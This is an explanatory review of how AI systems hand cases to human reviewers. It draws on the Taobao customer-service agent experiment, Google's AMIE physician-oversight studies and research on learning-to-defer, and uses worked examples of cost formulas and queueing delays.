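In one successful handover described in the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but got back only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through successfully. The worker who took over asked the customer to wait and then to confirm the order number, and found that the refund request had left out a service fee. The worker refunded the fee, and the customer was delighted. The worker didn't need a better summary to take the complaint seriously and look for the missing 55, because the customer had stated the problem plainly in the second round.

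It is unclear how often workers read the earlier conversation. Alibaba's logs record when a worker viewed a conversation or an order history, but the paper doesn't use them to compare takeovers where workers did this with those where they didn't.

### Effects on eligible and ineligible chats

The researchers compared how results changed for the two groups of workers after the agent started, so lasting differences between the workers don't affect the comparison. The table converts the paper's estimates and standard errors into changes with 95% confidence intervals.

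| Change due to the AI agent | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats |
|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −15.5% (−20.6 to −10.0) | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) |
| Average rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |
| Repeat contact within seven days, in percentage points | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |

Ineligible chats improved even though the agent didn't handle them. Supervising workers switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one, presumably because the agent had taken over some of their other work. Ineligible chats were 94% of the total, so this small gain offset the larger loss on eligible chats. Across all chats, the average rating rose by 0.055 points, which could be due to chance.

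The paper concludes that the agent had little effect on repeat contact. The evidence for this is weaker for eligible chats, because the interval extends to a rise of more than 5 points. When the researchers grouped the same data by hour instead of by day, they found a rise of 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9. A small increase in repeat contact therefore seems more likely than no change.

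### Ratings and repeat contact

A rating reflects how the customer felt about a chat, including its tone and speed. Repeat contact measures whether the same customer came back about the same problem, so it is closer to the resolution rate, and Alibaba uses it as a measure of resolution. Repeat contact also covers every chat, whereas customers rated only 17%.

The difference matters because one measure can change without the other. In an earlier Taobao experiment, Ni and colleagues studied an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution, which the worker could send, change or ignore. Customers gave better ratings, but the share who returned with the same problem within three days didn't change detectably. From the ratings alone, a company could have concluded that the assistant solved more problems.

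Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure. The customer in the double-charge case would count as a repeat contact if she wrote again to check on a refund that was already on its way, but as a success if she gave up on the shop and opened a dispute with her bank. In Alibaba's data, 43% of chats led to another contact within seven days, and some of those customers were probably just checking on progress. The measure is most useful for comparing two groups of similar customers, since such false alarms should affect both.

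### Three kinds of takeover

The agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. To see how the others turned out, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the agent started and matched each to a similar chat that a control worker handled from beginning to end. The table shows the difference within these pairs, again with 95% intervals.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contact, in points |
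|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm about a technical problem | 4,879 | +21% (17 to 25) | −0.01 (−0.18 to +0.17) | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.2) |
| Alarm about frustration | 954 | +50% (40 to 61) | −0.93 (−1.27 to −0.58) | +6.0 (+1.9 to +10.1) |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | +10% (3 to 17) | −0.52 (−0.89 to −0.16) | −3.2 (−6.9 to +0.5) |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −48% (−50 to −45) | −0.86 (−1.04 to −0.68) | −0.6 (−2.4 to +1.2) |

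The durations here differ from those in the paper because it treats differences in logarithms as percentage changes. That is approximately correct for small changes, but it gives a 48% fall as 64.6%.

After a technical alarm, workers matched the quality of fully human chats but took about a fifth longer. After a frustration alarm, they took one and a half times as long, ratings were almost a point lower, and more customers got in touch again. When workers chose to take over, ratings were between those for the two alarm types. These takeovers may have reduced repeat contact, although the interval is also consistent with no change.

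In the last row, customers whose chats the agent finished alone came back no more often than the matched customers, yet their ratings were nearly as low as those of the frustrated ones. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style. These chats were also much more common. When each kind of chat is weighted by its share of the total, chats without a takeover account for about two thirds of the fall in ratings, and frustration takeovers for less than a fifth. Most of the fall would therefore have remained even if human workers had fully restored the frustrated customers' satisfaction.

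The rating for frustration takeovers may also look worse than it should. Customers rated 23% of the chats in that comparison, against 15–17% in the others. If angry customers are more likely to leave ratings, the average overrepresents them. The rise in repeat contact isn't affected by who chooses to leave a rating.

### How much effort workers made

The paper attributes the poor results after frustration alarms to workers trying less hard. It measured what workers did after taking over, using chat logs for the first four rows below and a language model's grades for the rest. Human graders checked 500 chats and agreed with the model more than 90% of the time on each of these grades.

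| After the takeover | Technical alarm | Frustration alarm | Worker's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Rounds of conversation | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information, from 1 to 3 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
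| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

Workers were just as polite to frustrated customers, but they asked fewer questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help.

Most of these differences are small, though. Workers sent about one message fewer after a frustration alarm than after a technical one, and the one-second difference in reply times could be due to chance. The largest gap in the logs, in the worker's share of the rounds, is weak evidence of lower effort, because workers took part in nearly as many rounds as after other takeovers. Their share was lower mainly because the agent had kept going for longer. The gap in proactive behaviour is stronger evidence. Even so,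 the paper doesn't estimate how much of the fall in ratings or the rise in repeat contact came from lower effort.

The pattern may also have causes other than helplessness. A worker with three open chats and a fixed payment for each has a reason to spend less time on the one least likely to end well. Pay alone can't explain the pattern, because technical takeovers of eligible chats were paid under the same scheme, but it could make workers less willing to persist with difficult customers. Some customers may also have ended the chat early, leaving the worker fewer chances to ask questions or propose anything.

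The effort measures cover only chats that workers took over from the agent, not chats in which frustrated customers had dealt with a person from the start. If workers also ask less and offer less when a customer becomes angry with them directly, the AI agent isn't the cause.

### Did the takeovers come too late?

Takeovers prompted by frustration alarms came later in the conversation than the others. Dividing the average number of rounds after the takeover by the worker's average share gives a rough estimate of how long the agent had been talking: nearly seven rounds before a frustration alarm, about three before a technical alarm, and three and a half before a worker stepped in unprompted. The researchers also scored customers' mood in each round and found it still only moderately negative at the time of the earlier takeovers.

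This fits their view that a worker who arrives early finds a customer still willing to cooperate, and so makes more effort. It also points to a conflict between gathering context and arriving in time. A model that consults a stronger one too early has little context to pass on, but customers lose patience as the record grows. By the seventh round, the worker has the fullest account of the problem but is least likely to get a good rating.

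But nobody assigned the timing of takeovers at random. A frustration alarm goes off only after a customer is frustrated, so late takeovers and unhappy customers go together by design. Workers who stepped in early chose their chats and may have picked ones they could fix. The researchers read the chats and say the early takeovers included both technical and emotional problems, which makes them a poor comparison group for customers who were only frustrated. The difference between the two falls in rating, 0.93 and 0.52 points, could also be due to chance.

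### Did frustrated customers have harder problems?

The matching was meant to account for such differences. For every chat the agent had started, the researchers looked for one handled entirely by humans, with the same type of problem and a customer with a similar history. They also matched on the worker's past performance and on the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message, as scored by a language model. The matched chats look very similar on all of these measures.

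All of these measures describe the situation at the start of the chat, but frustration develops later. A first message such as "why can't I pay?" might come from someone with an expired card or from someone whose account Taobao has wrongly blocked. The second customer is more likely to become frustrated, whoever answers, and matching on the first message can't distinguish between the two.

A made-up example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose 40% of customers with an easy problem come back, and 55% of those with a hard one. Suppose also that 10% of the matched group, whose first messages were similar, have a hard problem, compared with 50% of the group that triggered the frustration alarm. The repeat rates would then be 41.5% for the matched group and 47.5% for the frustrated group. This 6-point gap is the same as in the experiment, although neither the AI agent nor the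 late takeover did any harm in this example.

The same bias makes two of the other results more trustworthy. Chats with a technical alarm were probably also harder than their matches, yet workers got the same ratings and repeat rates. Chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier, so harder customer problems are unlikely to explain the 0.86-point fall in their ratings.

In the paper's robustness checks, the agent didn't change how many chats workers handled at once, and the mix of problems stayed about the same after the agent started. These results support the randomized comparison between the two groups of workers, but not the comparison between kinds of takeover, which depends on what happened inside each chat.

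Alibaba could have run the frustration monitor on the control workers' chats, without acting on it, and compared customers who had triggered the same alarm. Better still, it could have made the alarm more sensitive for a random half of the chats. Comparing all the chats in each half would have shown whether earlier takeovers help once false alarms are counted. False alarms matter because workers were already taking over 65% of the agent's chats.

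For now, the randomized results are good evidence that the agent lowered ratings on eligible chats. The matched results make it only plausible that late takeovers and low effort contributed, but they do show that access to the conversation did not guarantee a good outcome.

A company could also give takeovers to a specialised team, which might notice trouble sooner. The researchers point out that this could wear the team out, and that other workers might lose the gain on ineligible chats. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that anyone who deals with frustrated customers all day should get extra training, incentives and recognition.

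### Field tests from 2026

The AI agent in the Taobao experiment dates from May 2024, and a current one would probably need human help less often. Newer field tests only partly show whether people have become better at giving that help.

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a system at the company T-Tech that hands single steps, rather than whole chats, to human operators. One model proposes the next action, such as clicking a button or sending a message, and a second model estimates whether an operator would approve it. If the score for an important action is too low, the system withholds it, so a doubtful message doesn't reach the customer. An operator, who can see the full chat history and the current state of the screen, carries out that step instead, and the first model continues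 from there.

In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, this reduced operators' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds without the system to 139 seconds with it. Operators who graded the results without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, but that figure includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, and a customer who wrote again later counted as a new session. Without a measure of repeat contact, it isn't possible to tell how many of these customers had given up.

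A second T-Tech experiment did measure it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared a new AI agent with an older scripted bot in support for a referral programme. Each group had about 17,500 conversations, and both systems could pass a customer to an operator. The new agent ended 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%, compared with 34.1%. Repeat contact would probably have been higher with the new agent if it had merely ended more conversations without solving the customer's problem. The experiment doesn't show how the agent would compare with people, and the results don't separate early takeovers from late ones.

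Counting only the replies that route users to a human can overstate a drop in handovers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a small test in March 2026 in which a redesigned assistant cut the share of replies that routed a user to a human at the user's request by almost half, from 5.60% to 3.08%. The rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%.

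In the second T-Tech experiment, human operators could also look at some records that the AI agent couldn't, which is a reason to involve them apart from their judgement or tone. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from old operator replies against the documents and customer records available to the agent. They could fully confirm only 74.8% of the claims, and about half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. An operator who takes over a case can therefore add new evidence, if they take the time to look for it.

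## Human experts who review cases an AI has passed to them

Taobao's workers probably had to work out for themselves why the AI agent had failed. An expert reviewer can instead receive a finished assessment that includes the likely answer, which saves work but risks anchoring the reviewer to that answer.

Google tested this kind of handoff with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an AI system that interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that asks about symptoms and medical history but may not suggest a diagnosis or treatment to the patient. It passes every case to a primary care physician, who decides what to tell the patient. AMIE defers regardless of its confidence because individual medical advice is a regulated activity and it lacks the authority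 to finish a case.

### What the physician receives

AMIE takes the patient's history and then asks further questions to distinguish between the likely diagnoses. Before ending the chat, it summarises what it has heard and invites the patient to correct any errors. It then writes a note in the standard medical SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). The physician sees the note, the chat and a draft reply in an interface called the clinician cockpit. The following example, for an invented patient with stomach pain, shows what each part of the note contains.

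| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Stomach pain for two days |
| Transcript | The whole chat between AMIE and the patient |
| Subjective | The pain started after a meal; no regular medicines |
| Objective | Temperature of 38.2 °C, measured at home |
| Assessment | Probably an inflamed gallbladder, possibly an ulcer, with reasons for each |
| Plan | Blood tests and an ultrasound today |
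| Draft message to the patient | The likely cause and the next steps, in plain language |

The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The ten physicians who helped design the cockpit all preferred the SOAP format and wanted the transcript to be easy to access so they could check the note against it.

This handoff message combines a structured form, the full record and the sender's answer. It doesn't let the physician ask the patient a quick question, and several physicians who used it said they missed being able to.

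### AMIE and human interviewers

Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one for AMIE and both human groups. The human interviewers followed the same ban on medical advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and 19 others rated the results.

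| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
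| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A language model graded the diagnoses and plans against the scenarios' answers, and physicians rated the overall quality. AMIE did best on most measures. But the table is not a general ranking of AI and clinicians, because the humans had no training in this unusual way of working, which suits a system that types quickly and follows instructions. The study also compared different senders using one format. AMIE both asked better questions and wrote fuller notes, so the results don't show how much the handoff message itself contributed.

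Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so this isn't a randomized comparison. In the new study, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human interviewers' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer.

### What the physicians missed or made worse

The reviewing physicians edited the notes often, and thought about 40% of the sections needed a change that mattered clinically. The independent raters mostly saw no benefit from the edits. In AMIE's 60 cases, editing improved the diagnoses in 4 (7%), made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. Edits improved the diagnoses more often when a human had written the note, in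 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 17% of the other group's.

When the AI is usually right, reviewers have more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix, as is also the case when language models review each other's answers. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression toward the mean may also play a part, since a diagnosis with a very high rating can fall much further than it can rise.

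The physicians did reliably correct one kind of error, misstatements of what a patient had said. AMIE made these errors at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 14.3% and 21% for the human groups. In one case it left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The physicians' corrections are good evidence for including the transcript, because a reviewer can't tell from the note alone that a symptom is missing.

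Reviewers were less successful with the message to the patient, which raters judged they had failed to edit appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. Part of this may be disagreement rather than error, and a gap in the handoff could have caused some of that disagreement. The cockpit didn't show whether the patient was contacting an emergency department or an ordinary clinic, and reviewers later asked for that information. A reviewer who assumed a clinic and a rater who assumed an emergency department could reasonably want different advice.

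In interviews, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They were writing the same note for the patient, other clinicians and sometimes billing. They also wanted options beyond sending the message or asking for a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a later version of AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by chat up to five days before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient's physician then received the transcript and a summary. Unlike the guardrailed version, this one told patients about possible diagnoses. Another physician watched each chat live and could stop it. None of these physicians had to stop a chat, but one corrected AMIE after it mistook a patient's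 past surgery for a future one.

The handoff often failed because physicians hadn't read the transcript or summary before the appointment. They returned surveys for 60 of the appointments, and in 16 of them they said they hadn't had a chance to read either one. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some physicians received the email outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once. In the other 44 surveys, physicians rated the preparation helpful in 75% and said in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

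Those changes may have been good or bad. The physicians who supervised the chats warned about anchoring, but the study had no comparison group to test for it because every patient used AMIE. Anchoring could even have improved AMIE's score. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched in 56%. The final diagnosis came from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and in 52 of 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it. If a physician had adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list, that would have counted as a success for AMIE. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, which fits this explanation, although those complaints may have been easier to diagnose.

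A randomized study could separate these possibilities. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with the healthcare company Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

### Should the reviewer see the AI's answer?

AMIE's reviewers always saw its diagnosis, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this directly, though with a much simpler task. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had already sorted the photographs and deferred the ones it was unsure about.

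Each participant judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 in each of four conditions: the photograph alone, the photograph with a message that the AI had deferred, the photograph with the AI's prediction, and the photograph with both. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time. They measured the participants' accuracy.

| | No mention of deferral | Told that the AI had deferred |
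|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

People did better when they knew the AI had deferred a photograph to them, but showing them the AI's prediction made them do worse. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but the researchers didn't measure time or effort.

Wrong predictions caused the harm. Compared with seeing only the photograph, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. Photographs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the AI too. When the AI was right, most participants would have given the same answer anyway, so its prediction could correct few answers. When it was wrong, participants were close to guessing and easier to sway. Less confident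 participants also followed the AI more.

If those two effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, showing the prediction would help only when the AI was right more than 63% of the time. A good deferral rule passes on the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong, so its answers to those cases are the least worth showing. In a large test set, the AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, compared with 97.8% of those it kept.

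The system deferred only about 1% of photographs, so an extra 3.5 points of accuracy on those adds only about 0.035 points to overall accuracy. But Bondi and colleagues estimate that reviewing only the deferred photographs would take at most 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all of them.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who knew the Serengeti photographs also did better when told about the deferral, but otherwise their results differed from the main group's. The evidence they cite on professionals is also mixed. In one experiment, wrong advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. In another study, staff who screened calls to a child-protection hotline recognised many of a risk model's mistakes.

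### Reasons without a verdict

Hiding everything the AI has worked out would waste useful information. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) explain that an expert who sees the machine's decision may rely on it too much, while one who receives a deferred case with nothing added has to decide unassisted. They propose that the machine write guidance for the expert without suggesting a decision. Their first results, on a medical diagnosis task, are promising but preliminary.

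In the double-charge case, "probably refund her, 65% confident" is a verdict. Guidance might be "the shop has already sent one refund, the money hasn't arrived, and her bank's deadline is Friday", which gives the colleague the facts that matter and leaves the decision to them.

Guided deferral also sends the expert the language model's reasoning about the case. In a pilot study reported in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024), every participant was more accurate with this guidance than without it, and on average they were also more accurate than the model. When they disagreed with the model, the guidance helped them reach the right answer even in cases the model had got wrong. The opposite happened with the Serengeti photographs. A likely reason is that people can check an argument, whereas a bare "no animal" gives them nothing to check. But in Ni's experiment with Qwen, a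 false argument made a wrong answer more persuasive, and a tired reviewer might respond the same way.

None of these studies compared giving the same experts a verdict, reasons, or both on the same cases, so the choice remains partly a matter of judgement. Telling the reviewer that the AI was unsure seems sensible, since it takes no extra effort and helped in the one experiment that isolated its effect. Because the SOAP format separates the findings from the assessment, the cockpit could show the subjective and objective parts first and reveal the assessment after the physician has written down a diagnosis, though none of these studies tried this. The physician would keep AMIE's fact-finding and could still compare their diagnosis with AMIE's, but the review would take somewhat longer.

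### Choosing the expert and the information together

The best information to send also depends on who will read it. The joint choice described in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* comes down to a formula: for a case $x$, pick the expert $j$ and the information source $k$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{loss}_{j,k} \mid x\,] + \beta_j + \gamma_k ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the source. Sending nothing extra is also an option, at a price of zero. The system has to choose before it sees what the source contains.

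Suppose the shop counts each wrong decision as a loss of 1, each review by a junior clerk as a loss of 0.02, each review by a senior clerk as 0.10, and fetching the payment log as 0.03.

| Who decides, and with what | Chance of error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Junior clerk alone | 30% | 0.32 |
| Junior clerk with the log | 5% | 0.10 |
| Senior clerk alone | 15% | 0.25 |
| Senior clerk with the log | 5% | 0.18 |

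A system that picked the clerk first would choose the senior one, because 0.25 is less than 0.32, and then add the log, bringing the figure to 0.18 per case. If it compared all four pairs instead, it would choose the junior clerk with the log, at 0.10.

Training can go wrong even when the system considers both which expert to choose and what information to give them. A natural method scores these choices separately and multiplies their training losses. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that this method can settle on the wrong expert, and that more data won't fix the problem. In the paper's example, one expert costs 0.10 alone and 0.90 with an expensive source, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert working alone. But with one common loss function, training effectively compares $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are an expert's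 costs without and with the source. The expensive source therefore counts against the first expert, who doesn't need it. The first expert gets 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system chooses the second, at twice the cost of the best choice.

Scoring every pair of expert and source avoids this mistake, but it can waste data when the training records contain only some of the sources. Suppose a pair always costs 0.20 and half the records, on average, include its source. The usual method starts from an upper limit on cost, here 1.3, and subtracts the average saving, counting twice each record that includes the source to make up for those that don't. If 4 of 10 records happen to include the source, the estimated cost is 0.42, and if 6 do, it is −0.02, although the true cost is 0.20 in both cases.

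The paper addresses this by using one expert without extra information as a reference, because that expert's result is available for every training record. Suppose the junior clerk alone is wrong in 20% of cases. Another pair of expert and information source is wrong in 10% of the cases the clerk gets right and 60% of those the clerk gets wrong. Its overall error rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 20\%$. Records without that source can't improve the estimates of 10% and 60%, but they still help estimate how often the clerk is wrong.

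The paper tested this method on two datasets, one with retrieved text as the extra information and one with sensitive attributes. With complete training records, the method had the lowest average loss at every price. For the same spending on information, training on incomplete records usually lowered the loss further, presumably because the money covered more cases. These losses come from development data, which the researchers also used to choose the reference expert, so they may make the method look slightly better than it is. The theory also treats each expert as a fixed function of the case and the information, which is a poor description of a person who gets tired or anchors on one kind of message.

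An expert's answer can also be worth paying for when it is wrong in a predictable way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high. The paper's system learns to correct such answers and accounts for the correction when choosing which expert to consult. On four test streams, it cost less than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. But it receives the true outcome of every case, including those where it consulted no expert, and few companies get that much feedback.

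### Deferral when reviewers are busy

A fixed fee for each expert also ignores the queue. When a reviewer is busy, one more case delays all the cases that arrive after it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the deferral rule. Let $h$ be the chance that the model's answer is right, and $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer. Let $M(b)$ be the full cost of deferring when $b$ cases are already waiting, which includes the review itself and all the extra waiting it will cause. The system should defer when

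$$h < 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

This is the threshold from the question-only cascade, with a receiver who is always right and a deferral penalty that depends on the queue. ($M$ also depends on how much of the planning period remains.) Suppose the penalty is 100 units for a wrong answer and 20 for a review. The threshold is then 0.8 when deferring causes no waiting, and 0.5 when it causes waiting with a penalty of 30. A model that is 60% sure should defer to an idle reviewer but answer the case itself when the reviewer has a backlog.

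If the reviewer finishes at most one case at a time and no more arrive, the total time cases spend waiting is proportional to $b(b+1)$, where $b$ is the number of cases in the backlog. Clearing ten cases therefore involves almost four times as much waiting as clearing five.

The system also has to learn how often its answers are right at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after they reach the front of the queue. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start to accept every answer at that level. It will then get no more feedback at that level, so it can't correct its estimate if it was too high.

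Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as reviews accumulate. In a run of 50,000 cases, their formula estimates 35% accuracy for a confidence level at which 18 of 20 reviewed answers were right, and 86% when 1,800 of 2,000 were right. The system therefore defers more cases at first to gather evidence, but the threshold still falls when the queue is long, which keeps reviewers from being overloaded.

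They prove that, in the worst case, the extra cost of having to learn these accuracies grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. With a hundred times as many cases, the total extra cost would be about ten times as high, and the extra cost per case about a tenth as high. In a test on medical exam questions, with Qwen3-4B as the model, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert finished each deferred question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when the expert was slower.

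The paper assumes that experts always give the right answer, but AMIE's reviewers did not always do so. It also assumes that the experts' speed doesn't depend on what the system sends them, but in practice a reviewer who has to search for missing facts finishes fewer cases an hour.

### How missing context lengthens the queue

A standard model of a queue shows how much this can matter. Suppose one reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive, and both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly (in technical terms, a Poisson process and an exponential distribution). If $\lambda$ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear $\mu$ per hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

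$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

hours, as long as $\mu$ is greater than $\lambda$. Take 7 arrivals an hour. A reviewer who gets everything needed in the handoff message clears 12 cases an hour, so a case takes $1/(12-7)$ of an hour, or 12 minutes. If missing context cuts the rate to 8 an hour, it takes $1/(8-7)$, or 60 minutes.

| Average review, in minutes | Cases cleared per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case, including waiting |
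|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 58% | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 10 | 70% | 20 minutes |
| 7.5 | 8 | 88% | 60 minutes |
| 8 | 7.5 | 93% | 120 minutes |

When a reviewer slows from 12 cases an hour to 8, each review takes only 2.5 minutes longer, but the average case takes 48 minutes longer, and nearly all of that extra time is spent waiting. Timing only the reviews would miss most of this delay. Another half minute per review doubles the average case's total time. At 7 cases an hour or fewer, the queue keeps growing.

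Long delays also become much more common. In this model, the chance that a case takes more than $t$ hours is $e^{-t/W}$. Fewer than 1% of cases take over an hour with complete context, compared with 37% with the slower reviews. A delay that long would be serious for a customer whose bank stops accepting disputes that afternoon.

The company could shorten the queue by deferring less. To get back to 12 minutes with a reviewer who clears 8 cases an hour, it would have to cut arrivals from 7 to 3 an hour and let the AI settle the other 4. If the AI is right on 60% of those and the reviewer would have been right on 90%, the company would get 1.2 more wrong answers an hour. Poor context can therefore lower accuracy even on cases that the reviewer never sees.

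Real queues don't follow the formula exactly. Waits are shorter when all reviews take about the same time, and longer when cases arrive in bursts, for example after a payment system fails. Reviewers may also hurry when they see a backlog, which shortens the queue but probably leads to more mistakes.

A longer message does not always shorten the queue, because the reviewer has to read it. If the full record saves 2.5 minutes of searching but takes 3 minutes longer to read than a summary, cases wait longer. AMIE's reviewers suggested a simple improvement. The system often described the patient's symptoms in one large paragraph, and they asked for bullet points, with the story of the current illness separate from the routine list of other symptoms.
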